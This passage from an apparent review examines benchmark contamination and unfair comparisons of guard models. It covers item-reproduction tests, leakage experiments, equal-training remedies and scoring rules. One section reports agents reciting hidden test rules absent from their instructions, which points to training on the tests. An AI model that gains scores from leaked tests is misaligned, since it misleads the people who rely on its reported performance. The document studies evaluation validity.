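Researchers can also try to make a model write out test items. An early version of this method gives the model the beginning of an item and checks whether it continues with the exact words. Xu and colleagues checked the next five tokens at five points in each item. Qwen-1.8B got all five continuations right for 223 examples in GSM8K's training split and 25 in MATH's test split. The objection is that the beginning of an item can make the rest easier to guess.

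Qin and colleagues avoid the problem by looking only for items that do not appear in the prompt. They tested four base models, which are language models that have been through pretraining but not yet the further training that makes a chatbot, on 20 benchmarks. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model a few solved examples and one test question, the usual way to test a base model.
2. Let it keep writing after it has answered, up to a fixed length.
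3. Compare what it writes with the rest of the test set, ignoring the question and examples in the prompt.
4. Count another test item as leaked only if the model reproduces the complete question, any options or accompanying text, and the reference answer together.

The comparison ignores capitalization and spacing but does not accept paraphrases. For a programming problem, the model must reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program does not count. The table shows the share of each benchmark's test items that leaked under this rule, followed by each model's average score over all 20 benchmarks.

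| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with no credit for leaked items | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

Baidu's ERNIE reproduced nearly all of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. In one output it continued through the test set in order and copied the misspelling "examble". After one OpenBookQA question, it wrote 15 more items, 14 of which matched the test set exactly. The chance that it produced so much exact text without training on some copy of it is negligible.

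Such a match proves exposure only if the model could not have worked out the text from something else. WinoGrande, for example, consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model that sees one sentence can often guess the other. All four models matched between 12.6% and 14.4% of that benchmark, and Qin and colleagues do not count these matches as evidence of leakage. A match that does prove exposure does not measure how much the exposure raised the score. It also does not prove intent, since the developers may have collected a copy of the benchmark from the web without noticing.

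A model that reproduces no test items may still have seen the test. It may have trained on paraphrases, seen each item too rarely to recite it, or needed a different prompt to reproduce it. The measured leakage rate can also depend heavily on what counts as a match. HumanEval+ uses the same questions as HumanEval but tests the programs more thoroughly, and some of its reference solutions differ. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% of the items counted as leaked because the model also had to reproduce the reference solution.

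Many finished products are also unlikely to recite benchmark items. A guard model that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" cannot do so, though its base model might.

More indirect signs can appear in agents. Terminal-Bench 4.0 checks agents' work with hidden tests, some of which enforce rules that the task instructions do not mention. In one task, an agent has to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. When Qin and colleagues asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the instructions contained none of them. An automatic judge found that Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed at least one hidden rule in 51.5% of tasks, compared with 9.1% for its predecessor, Kimi-K3. When the agents were solving tasks instead of listing instructions, hidden rules appeared in 14.3% and 1.6% of tasks.

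A capable agent may guess some sensible rules, so these rates are weaker evidence than word-for-word recitation. An earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker makes guessing a less likely explanation. They edited a task file so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule.

### Does zero credit over-correct?

Qin and colleagues adjust each model's score by counting every leaked item as wrong while keeping the total number of items the same. This lowers ERNIE's average from 85.17 to 68.55 and moves it from first place to last. The adjustment assumes that a model could not have solved any leaked item without seeing it beforehand, which is very unlikely for easy benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, the other three models scored between 88% and 96% without reproducing any items.

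The published figures also allow a less severe adjustment, which excludes the leaked items. Dividing the zero-credit score by the share of remaining items gives the accuracy on those items. For ERNIE on OpenBookQA, this is 14.2 ÷ 14.6, or about 97%.

| Benchmark | ERNIE's original score | With zero credit | On the remaining items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100 (six items) |
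| OpenBookQA | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97 |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 17.2 | 86 |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2 | 32.8 | 50 |

The leak seems to have raised ERNIE's score on GPQA-Main, a set of graduate-level science questions. ERNIE got about 76% of the leaked questions right but only 50% of the others, close to the other models' overall scores of 48% to 51%. The leak may have made little difference on OpenBookQA, where ERNIE did almost equally well on the questions it had not reproduced.

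Applying the same calculation to all 20 benchmarks gives averages of about 78 for DeepSeek, 80 for Hy3, 80 for MiMo and 84 for ERNIE, so ERNIE would stay in first place. Its fall to last place depends on giving zero credit for leaked items, and the leak rates alone do not show that it is the weakest of the four.

Leaving out the leaked items probably corrects too little, however. ERNIE may have seen many of the remaining items without reciting them, and training on some items of a benchmark can help with the rest. In the extreme case of HumanEval+, ERNIE recited nearly all the questions, yet most of them stay in the calculation. ERNIE came first or tied for first on five of the six benchmarks of which it reproduced less than 0.1%. This suggests some of its lead is real, but it had seen so many other test sets that it may have seen these too.

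The zero-credit score is best read as a pessimistic estimate. Even the cleaner models lose some points unfairly, because more than a third of the deductions for DeepSeek and Hy3 come from WinoGrande, where the matches are not evidence of leakage. A fairer ranking would leave out WinoGrande and score all four models on the items that none of them reproduced, so that they are at least compared on the same questions.

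### Inherited exposure

A developer who fine-tunes a base model also inherits whatever that model was trained on. Qin and colleagues warn that public base models are not necessarily a clean starting point for research, and guard developers rely heavily on them. Suppose a team builds a guard on a base model that has memorised ToxicChat. The team can truthfully say it did not fine-tune on ToxicChat, and a search of its fine-tuning data would find nothing. If the baselines started from cleaner models, the comparison would unintentionally favour the new guard.

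A model can also be exposed to a benchmark through training data that another model generated. Yang and colleagues, for example, found reworded HumanEval problems in GPT-3.5's output. Guard developers often use language models to write harmful prompts or label examples. If one of those models was trained on a safety benchmark, its output may contain reworded test items or follow the benchmark's labelling patterns, and the guard's developers would have no obvious way of knowing.

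It is hard to predict how much a guard would gain from this. The base model may have been trained on the prompts without their labels, and fine-tuning may not teach the guard to use what the base model memorized. Missing labels would matter little for a benchmark like Gadzi Język, where every prompt is harmful.

Developers can reduce the risk by running a reproduction test on the base model before they fine-tune it. If the model reproduces a benchmark, they can choose another base or leave that benchmark out of the comparison. If it reproduces nothing, that is only weak evidence that it didn't train on the benchmark. A stronger option is to use a base model with public training data, such as OLMo, and search that data for the test items.

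Another option is to build the new guard and a baseline on the same model, so that both inherit whatever exposure to the test data that model had. Nvidia's comparison of Llama Guard with further-trained versions of it is an example. Researchers can rarely do this for every baseline, and they cannot do it for a commercial service whose base model is secret.

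## How much can exposure change a score or a ranking?

Even when there is firm proof that a baseline trained on test items, the number of points it gained from them is still unknown. Comparing its accuracy on the exposed items with its accuracy on the rest can mislead, as rescoring after an overlap search can, because the two groups may differ in difficulty. For example, items that many websites have copied are more likely to end up in training data, and they may also be easier.

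Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random which items a model sees. The exposed and unexposed items will then be equally hard on average, so any gap too large to be chance must come from the exposure. Better still, they can train two models, each on the items withheld from the other, and compare results on the same item with and without exposure.

### A gap of 14 points between images

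Duplicate images illustrate how hard it is to interpret a score gap without controls. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) searched LAION, a collection of about 400 million web images, for copies of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. They then tested OpenCLIP, an image model trained on LAION.

| ImageNet images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 54.18% |
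| The 2,281 with a near-identical image in LAION | 67.65% |
| The rest | 53.54% |
| A random sample of 2,281 | 54.84% |

The images with near-duplicates have an advantage of 14.11 points over the rest. The random sample scores about the same as the whole set, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the duplicated images may have been easier from the start, for example because people tend to repost pictures that show their subject clearly. The results for exact duplicates are some evidence of this. Their advantage was only 6.0 points, and if exposure explained everything, exact copies should have helped at least as much as near-copies. However, there were only 271 exact duplicates, so that figure is imprecise.

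Even if exposure caused the entire 14.11-point gap, it hardly affected the benchmark score. The duplicated images make up 4.6% of the set, so the effect on the overall score is 0.64 points, the difference between 54.18% and 53.54%.

Exposure can also lower a score. Ramos and colleagues tested ResNet-50, an older image classifier, which had trained on the images and labels in ImageNet's training split. It classified 80% of all validation images correctly. For those with a near-duplicate in the training split, it got 96% right when the two copies had the same label and 31% when the labels differed. Images given two different labels are probably ambiguous and would have been hard anyway, but a model that had learned the other label would also produce this pattern. A guard could lose points in the same way if it had trained on a ToxicChat prompt with a label that another team had assigned under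 a different rule.

### LeakScale

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measures the effect of exposure directly, using 2,048 families of small programming tasks, half in Python and half in SQL. In each task, the model has to choose one missing value from four options. For example, a Python task might ask for all records with a value at or above some threshold, with 3, 5, 7 and 9 as the options. Each task is printed with a random key, which a private register links to the correct option. Nothing else in the task indicates which option is correct, so a model that hasn't seen the register's entry can only guess.

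Singh ran the code for all four options in advance and kept a family only if one option passed every hidden test and each of the others failed at least a quarter of them. The experiment then had four steps:

1. Divide the 1,024 families in each language into two halves, balanced by type of task, correct option and position of the correct option.
2. Train two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights for a language model, each on the answers to one half. Each answer appears 64 times, and both adapters also train on the same unrelated material.
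3. Test both adapters on every family, 16 times each.
4. For each family, subtract the accuracy of the adapter that had not seen the answer from the accuracy of the one that had, and average the differences.

Singh does not say that the division into halves was random. This matters little here because each family is compared with itself, so differences in difficulty cancel out. The table shows accuracy on the original tasks, then the gain from exposure, in percentage points, on three versions of the tasks.

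| Model and language | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain, original | Gain, reworded | Gain, restructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

All twelve gains are clearly above zero. The margins of error for the original tasks range from 0.4 to 1.5 points, but they cover only variation between families. Singh trained one adapter for each half, so it is unknown how much the gains would change if someone repeated the training.

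The restructured tasks rename the database tables and columns, or the fields of the Python records, but exposure still added 2.80 to 5.60 points. Every version of a task kept its key, and half the training examples for each family consisted of little more than the key, the options and the answer. A model could therefore use the key to recall the answer and ignore the rest of the task. Ordinary test items have no such key, so the result is weak evidence about whether rewriting them removes the effect of a leak.

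The size of the gains also depends on how Singh set up the test. The adapters ran at only 28% to 44% of full strength, and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, was 0.7 in three of the four settings and 1.8 in the other. Full-strength adapters would probably have produced larger gains, since the models had trained on each answer 64 times. The two largest gains came from the two settings with the strongest adapters, so the table doesn't show whether Gemma or Mistral benefits more from exposure.

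### What the chance-level scores imply

Without exposure, the adapters scored about 25%, as expected from guessing among four options. The gains in LeakScale therefore come entirely from leakage. Training on one half of the families did not improve scores on the other half, because knowing one secret answer does not help in working out another.

A model can answer many items on an ordinary benchmark without having seen them, which limits how much exposure can raise its score. In LeakScale, Gemma gained 10.66 points on the SQL tasks, about 14% of the 75 points left to gain. If a model that scores 78% without exposure closed the same share of its remaining gap, it would gain only about three points.

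But gains may also be larger on ordinary items. If a model gives two answers similar probability, weak memorization of the right one may be enough for the model to choose it. Training on some items can also improve a model's performance on others, as Spiesberger and colleagues found. LeakScale rules out both effects by design. Its gains could therefore overestimate or underestimate those on another benchmark, even one with the same amount of exposure.

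### What makes the effect larger or smaller

The amount of exposure has a large and uneven effect. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models (34 million to 344 million parameters) from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They kept the total amount of training text for each model the same, so extra copies replaced web text.

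Models trained on up to 10 copies scored about as badly as those trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. Those 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text and about 20% of the smallest's, yet larger models gained more from any given number of copies.

A single copy did leave a trace in the models' loss, a measure of how badly they predict the text of the reference solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with different amounts of computing, C:

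loss = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the loss that would remain however much computing went into training. Without contamination, E was 3.594, and almost all the models that had trained on even one copy of the test achieved a lower loss. The curve extrapolates from five small model sizes with one training run each, so this is weak evidence that one copy lowers loss more than unlimited clean training would. The more useful result is that one copy changed the models' predictions without noticeably raising their scores. Token probabilities may therefore reveal exposure that made no difference to a comparison.

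The gains came from memorising exact problems. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed the wording or the numbers, scores fell to between 0.00% and 0.04%, about the same as without contamination. By contrast, Yang and colleagues almost doubled Llama 2's score on the original MMLU questions by training it on reworded versions. Llama 2 was a far larger model and could already answer some of the questions, so it was probably better able to connect two versions of the same question. MMLU is also multiple choice, so a model only has to pick the right option, whereas MATH requires a whole solution.

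Further training can undo the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models on up to 16 times as much text, all of it new. The extra text improved the test loss of clean models but worsened that of heavily contaminated ones, as the copies became a smaller share of the training data. It worsened the loss of the 34-million-parameter models only above about 32 copies, but for the 93-million-parameter models the turning point was a single copy.

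Fine-tuning on MATH's training split had a similarly mixed effect. It lowered the test loss of models with fewer than 10 copies, made no difference at 10, and raised it for those with more than 10. On problems with changed numbers, fine-tuning helped in 14 of 17 conditions, so the contaminated models apparently got better at mathematics while forgetting the test. If this carries over to guards, fine-tuning a contaminated base model could remove some of the advantage it inherited, but experiments with models this small are not enough to rely on.

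Temperature and answer length matter because a model that relies on a memorised solution must reproduce it without a serious error. If it picks the right next token 99% of the time, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 tokens without an error, but only a 2% chance of completing 400. A higher temperature makes errors more likely. At 1,000 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of 40, to the level of uncontaminated models. With 10 copies or fewer, scores only halved. For the largest model with 316 copies, the same change lowered accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of 400.

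The calculation with a fixed 99% underestimates the chance that a heavily contaminated model finishes a memorised solution, because such models become more certain as they get further into it. If their certainty grows fast enough, the chance of finishing levels off above zero however long the solution is. Scores generally fall as solutions get longer, but Schaeffer and colleagues describe the shape of the decline differently in their text and in a figure caption.

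A guard model usually outputs a single label, often at a temperature of 0. It has fewer chances to make a mistake than a model that has to write out a proof, so it may need much less exposure to benefit.

### Leaks in forecasting benchmarks

In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced 401 datasets through the papers on 22 forecasting models in use and found that only 6% had never been part of any model's training data. The makers of one benchmark had unknowingly included three datasets that some of the models had trained on.

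Meyer and colleagues report that the exposed models had mean squared errors "47% - 184% lower" than the best unexposed ones on these datasets. On the other datasets, the best forecasting model led by only 0.3% to 14%. An error cannot fall by more than 100%, and they do not define the ratio. The most likely explanation is that they divided the difference by the smaller error, which would mean that the unexposed models' errors were 47% to 184% higher. On that reading, the usual reduction is:

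reduction = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + reported figure)

| Datasets | Reported advantage | Reduction in error, if this reading is right |
|---|---|---|
| In some models' training data | 47% to 184% | 32% to 65% |
| Not in their training data | 0.3% to 14% | 0.3% to 12% |

The advantage is still much larger on the leaked datasets. But the comparison is observational, and those three datasets may have suited the exposed models for other reasons.

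Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) made a closer comparison in *GIFT-Eval*. They trained the forecasting model Moirai on data that did not overlap with their benchmark, and compared it with an earlier Moirai whose training data overlapped slightly. In Meyer and colleagues' summary, the exposed version's average percentage error was lower by 4 points for the small model, 13 for the medium and 34 for the large. Six pairs of results appear under two datasets, probably by mistake, but counting each pair once changes these figures only to about 5, 14 and 32.

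As in the MATH experiments, larger models seem to gain more from exposure. The advantage also grew with the length of the forecast, from 8 points for short forecasts to 29 for long ones, whereas on MATH the effect was weaker for long solutions. Distant values may simply be harder to predict without exposure, which leaves more to gain. The effect also varied between datasets. On one set of Seattle traffic data, the large model's error on medium-length forecasts was 0.33 with exposure and 0.85 without. On a taxi dataset, the exposed model did worse, with an error of 0.71 against 0.60. Since the two versions of Moirai also differed in the rest of their training data, some of these differences may not be due to the leak.

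A forecasting model can benefit even from training on data that contains no test values. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz in which two models predicted passenger numbers on the Madrid metro without having trained on any metro data. One had trained on bus, road and train traffic up to the start of the test period, and the other on the same traffic through to the end of it. The first had an average error of 439 and the second 248, which is 43% lower.

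The Madrid series are unusually similar to one another, so Meyer and colleagues also ran a test in which related series made up less of the training data. They trained two models on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and had them predict the American S&P 500 index in 2020. One model's stock data ended before the pandemic, and the other's continued through the crash. The second model's error up to 1 May was 12% lower on average over ten runs, and it was lower in eight of them. After that date, the two models did about equally well.

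### When a ranking changes

Large gaps between systems can persist despite a lot of exposure. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) checked whether language models could reproduce the answer options of MMLU questions. It then removed the 6,547 of 14,042 questions (46.6%) that at least one model had both apparently memorised and answered correctly. The ranking stayed largely the same, with Gemini 2.0 Flash narrowly ahead of GPT-4o.

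When Hidayat and colleagues removed all the apparently memorised questions, whether or not the model had answered them correctly, GPT-4o moved slightly ahead and the other positions did not change. The models compared differed greatly in size, and the researchers note that exposure could matter more among models of similar size.

Neither way of removing questions reliably measures how much exposure inflates scores. Removing questions because a model got them right lowers its score even if it never saw them. The detector also wrongly flagged questions with standard options such as "True, False". And models often got questions wrong that they appeared to have memorised. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 51% of its flagged questions correctly, and a DeepSeek model 39%. The choice of correction can matter as much as the leak, as with the four base models whose order reversed only when leaked items received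 no credit.

### How much exposure would explain a two-point lead?

The accounting identity from the start turns these gains into a rough test of a reported result. Suppose a method leads its baseline by two points, only the method was exposed, and its accuracy on the other items did not change. Exposure then accounts for the whole lead if:

share of items exposed = lead ÷ gain on the exposed items

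| Assumed gain | Points | Share of items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest in LeakScale, original tasks | 3.22 | 62% |
| Highest in LeakScale, original tasks | 10.66 | 19% |
| Near-duplicate images | 14.11 | 14% |

If an audit finds that the method trained on 10% of the items, these gains would inflate its score by 0.3 to 1.4 points, too little to erase a two-point lead. At 30%, the inflation would be 1.0 to 4.2 points, and whether the lead remained would depend on which gain was closest to the truth. At 70%, the inflation would be 2.3 to 9.9 points, enough to erase the lead even with the smallest gain.

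The three gains can't be used to predict how much another system would gain. The LeakScale figures come from weakened adapters, 64 repetitions of each answer, and questions that nobody could answer without exposure. The image figure comes from one model and may partly reflect easier images. A guard trained on a prompt once, as part of a large training set, could gain almost nothing, while one fine-tuned repeatedly on labelled test prompts could get nearly all of them right. The range helps check how sensitive a conclusion is to leakage, but the true gain may lie outside it.

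Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, which limits how much exposure can raise any system's score. If a guard would get 95% of the exposed items right without exposure, it can gain at most five points on them, so at least 40% of all items would have to be exposed to add two points to its overall score. In the worked example at the start, where the method's true accuracy was 76%, a little over 8% was enough. High-scoring guards therefore need more exposed items to produce the same false lead, although the leads between them are often smaller too.

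These minimum shares assume that exposure has no effect on accuracy on the unexposed items. If it also raised accuracy on those items by one point, a gain of 10.66 points on the exposed items would produce a two-point lead with about 10% of the items exposed, instead of 19%.

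## If no system saw the test set, what else can make the comparison unfair?

A new method can have an unfair advantage over its baselines even if none of them trained on any item from the benchmark. It may have been trained on the same kind of task, its training data may resemble the test more closely, or the researchers may have scored it under more favourable rules. Searching the training data for test items would not reveal any of these advantages.

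### Practice on the same kind of task

Newer language models often beat older ones trained with the same amount of compute. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, suspected that much of this lead came from familiarity with the test tasks. From late 2023, developers began to report mixing instruction data into pretraining, or choosing pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard this as cheating, and compare it to athletes training at altitude before the 1968 Mexico City Olympics, a practice the organisers never banned.

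They tested 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K. To compare models built with different amounts of computing, they fitted this formula:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the accuracy expected from guessing, C is pretraining compute, and c is the value of log C below which models only guess. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal pretraining compute. This lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

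Their remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test:

1. Collect training examples that pose the same kind of task. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems.
2. Fine-tune every model on all of these examples, in this case three times over.
3. Run the benchmark and compare the new scores.

After this training, the newer models' lead was 0.5 points on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero. To check the method, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also fine-tuned older models on the task data and compared them with the same models without that training. The fine-tuned versions led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Further training of both groups reduced each lead to 0.6 points.

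Equal scores after equal training could mean that the newer models had only been better at taking the test, or that the training taught the older models knowledge or skills the newer ones already had. The second explanation is a serious possibility for GSM8K, because 600,000 problems can teach a model a lot of mathematics. It is less likely for MMLU, which asks about subjects such as law and medicine that the practice questions mostly do not cover.

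A further experiment supports the first explanation for multiple-choice tests. Researchers can list the four options and ask the model to pick one, as MMLU does, or compute the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer and older models differed by about a point or less under the second method. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points on the same questions. On MMLU, the newer models' lead of about seven points almost disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the options. This suggests that the newer models were mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions, and that memorised answers are an unlikely explanation for their lead.

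### Do rankings become more consistent?

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model on each benchmark's own training split, tried three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on validation data. They then used Kendall's τ to measure how well the benchmarks' rankings agreed. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

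The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs instead of 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

Fine-tuning could in principle make rankings agree without making them more accurate, but Zhang and colleagues have some evidence against this. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how well the base models predicted texts from 2025, which were newer than any of the models. This ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. The average was only 0.51 for models that their developers had already tuned to follow instructions. They also left out six benchmarks with anomalies, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models, so the results apply to benchmarks on which fine-tuning works.

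### Equal practice without a training set

Many benchmarks come without training data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, propose a version of the remedy that needs only one labelled example. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earn a reward:

1. Reward the model for correct answers to the labelled example, so that it learns the expected format.
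2. Have the model answer each test question 32 times, treat its most common answer as correct, and reward the answers that match.

Wang and Heckel applied this remedy to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other teams had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. The fine-tuned versions had led the base model by 27 points on average, and the remedy nearly eliminated that gap. Part of the 27 points may come from differences in set-up, because the original scores were taken from earlier papers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a version trained on the output of a stronger model, kept a consistent lead, so the remedy can still reveal differences between models.

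The gap did not always close completely. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a small Llama base model had scored 0.6% and a fine-tuned version 50.0%. After equal practice they scored 40.5% and 46.3%, which left a gap of almost six points, though the base model had evidently been able to solve many of the problems already.

The procedure trains models on the test questions without their answers. This would normally count as an input leak. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained on half of MATH500 and tested on the other half, and accuracy was almost the same on both halves.

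Using the most common answer as the reward is riskier. In a test on clinical diagnosis, a small Qwen model that skipped the labelled example ended up answering "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. Its accuracy was 25%, so the failure was obvious. On a guard benchmark that contains only attacks, a guard that failed in a similar way by always answering "unsafe" would score 100%.

### What equal training does not measure

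Even when systems are given the same training, the result can depend heavily on the training data. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small Qwen model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points. Someone who chose the data after seeing such results could influence which system won. The results of Wang and Heckel's own procedure varied by less than one point when they changed the labelled example. In a test on GSM8K, their procedure took 6.6 times as much computation as ordinary testing, while fine-tuning on a large dataset took 32 times as much.

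Another objection is that equal training measures a system's potential, whereas a customer may use the system as it comes. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend reporting scores both as released and after equal training. Outsiders usually cannot fine-tune a commercial moderation service, so they can usually report only the first score. For a guard with public weights, the second score matters if its operator plans to train it further.

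Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with its base model, Llama 2, on ToxicChat. Without extra training, Llama 2 produced only malformed output, so they gave it an AUPRC of zero, against 0.626 for Llama Guard. They then fine-tuned both models on ToxicChat's training split. Llama Guard did about as well with 20% of the data as Llama 2 did with all of it, and it did better when both had the same amount. Llama Guard's earlier safety training therefore helped, but the original gap of 0.626 arose mostly because Llama 2 could not produce the required output format.

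### Training data that resembles the test

Two systems can have the same amount of training on a task and still differ in how closely their training data resembles the test set. Developers can increase this resemblance on purpose. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes ranking documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, training a fast classifier to recognise the most similar tenth, and using it to select pretraining data. FLUX's developers used a similar filter.

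A system's training data can also be close to the test set because of the system's purpose. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) built TWGuard by fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 prompts, mostly from Taiwanese chatbot users and an online forum, and kept the rest of the collection for testing. TWGuard's F1 was 0.289 higher than Llama Guard 3's. Its false alarm rate was 0.037 (94.9%) lower than the strongest baseline's, which implies rates of about 0.2% and 3.9%. This is good evidence that local training data helps in Taiwan, but weak evidence that the team's training method is better than anyone else's, because the baselines had not trained on this collection.

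*ShieldGemma* (2024), which presents a family of guards from Google, acknowledges the same advantage. On Google's own test data, the guards beat GPT-4 at identifying each type of harm. The developers say they expected this because their guards had trained on similar data and GPT-4 had no specific training for the task.

### Correcting for closeness with effective robustness

Research on image recognition offers a way to correct for closeness without retraining anything. Models that do well on a familiar test usually do well on an unfamiliar one too, so researchers can predict the second score from the first. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats this prediction:

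effective robustness = accuracy on the unfamiliar test − predicted accuracy

logit(predicted accuracy) = w × logit(accuracy on the familiar test) + b

The logit of an accuracy x is ln(x ÷ (1 − x)). Researchers estimate w and b from many models. If w is 1 and b is −0.5, for example, a model with 80% accuracy on the familiar test should get about 71% on the unfamiliar one. A model that gets 75% there has an effective robustness of about four points.

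An early study, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), found that the main high-accuracy models with positive effective robustness had trained on much more data than usual. This suggested that larger datasets made models more robust. But the calculation of effective robustness assumes that the familiar test resembles every model's training data equally closely.

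*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that this assumption can change which models seem more robust. It compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models seemed more robust when ImageNet was the familiar test, and the ImageNet models did when the test was drawn from YFCC. In both cases, the models trained on the other dataset scored lower on the familiar test, so the formula predicted lower scores for them and they beat the predictions more easily.

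Shi and colleagues therefore used one familiar test for each source of training data:

logit(predicted accuracy) = w₁ × logit(accuracy on familiar test 1) + w₂ × logit(accuracy on familiar test 2) + b

The table shows average effective robustness in points over four unfamiliar tests. LAION is the collection of web images mentioned earlier.

| Comparison | Trained on | ImageNet as the only familiar test | Two familiar tests |
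|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| ImageNet and LAION | LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The apparent advantage of the YFCC and LAION models mostly disappears. Part of the improvement is automatic, because adding a second predictor never worsens the fit to the same models. The results for OpenCLIP models trained on LAION are more convincing, because Shi and colleagues did not use those models to fit the formula. Their average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on one of the four tests.

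The correction would be hard to apply to guards. Researchers need to know what every system trained on and have a test from each source of training data. Shi and colleagues also used over 100 models for each comparison. Llama Guard's original comparison includes a test close to Meta's data and another close to OpenAI's, but it has only three systems. The formula has three adjustable numbers, so it could normally fit the three ToxicChat scores exactly, which would give every system an effective robustness of zero, however good or bad it was.

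### Different definitions of harm

Guards also differ in what their developers want them to flag, but a test set follows only one policy. Chu and colleagues point out that the right label can vary even within one language. A prompt about same-sex marriage may need different labels in Singapore and Taiwan, although people speak Mandarin in both places.

Researchers have to choose how to score a system whose categories do not match the test. Inan and colleagues used three rules:

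- **Maximum over categories.** A text's score is the highest score that the system gives it in any of its own categories.
- **One against all.** For each category, texts in that category count as positive and all others as negative, including texts that are harmful in other ways.
- **One against benign.** Texts in the category count as positive and safe texts as negative, while texts with other harms are left out.

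They applied the maximum rule to the commercial services' overall scores. This gives a service credit for catching a harmful text under the wrong category, but it also penalises policies broader than the test's. For example, Perspective has a category for profanity, so a harmless prompt with a swear word could count as a false alarm. More categories also create more chances for error. If a safe text had a 2% chance of a high score in each category, independently of the others, Perspective's six categories would produce a false alarm 11% of the time, and the eleven in OpenAI's service 20% of the time.

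Llama Guard could avoid much of this problem because its prompt can list the test's own categories. Listing them raised its AUPRC on OpenAI's test set from 0.837 to 0.847. This gives Llama Guard a slight advantage in the overall comparison, though the gain did not change the ranking on that test set.

The two rules for single categories can give very different results for the same system. Suppose a test has 100 violent texts, 100 texts with other harms and 800 safe texts. When asked to find violence, a guard flags 90 of the violent texts, 60 of the texts with other harms and 20 of the safe texts.

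| Rule | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One against all | 90 | 80 | 10 | 0.67 |
| One against benign | 90 | 20 | 10 | 0.86 |

Inan and colleagues scored Llama Guard by the stricter rule, one against all. They scored the baseline services by a more lenient rule whenever the test followed a policy other than the service's own, and they warn that this rule can make results look too good. The difference favours the baselines, so it cannot explain why Llama Guard scored highest in every category on Meta's test set.

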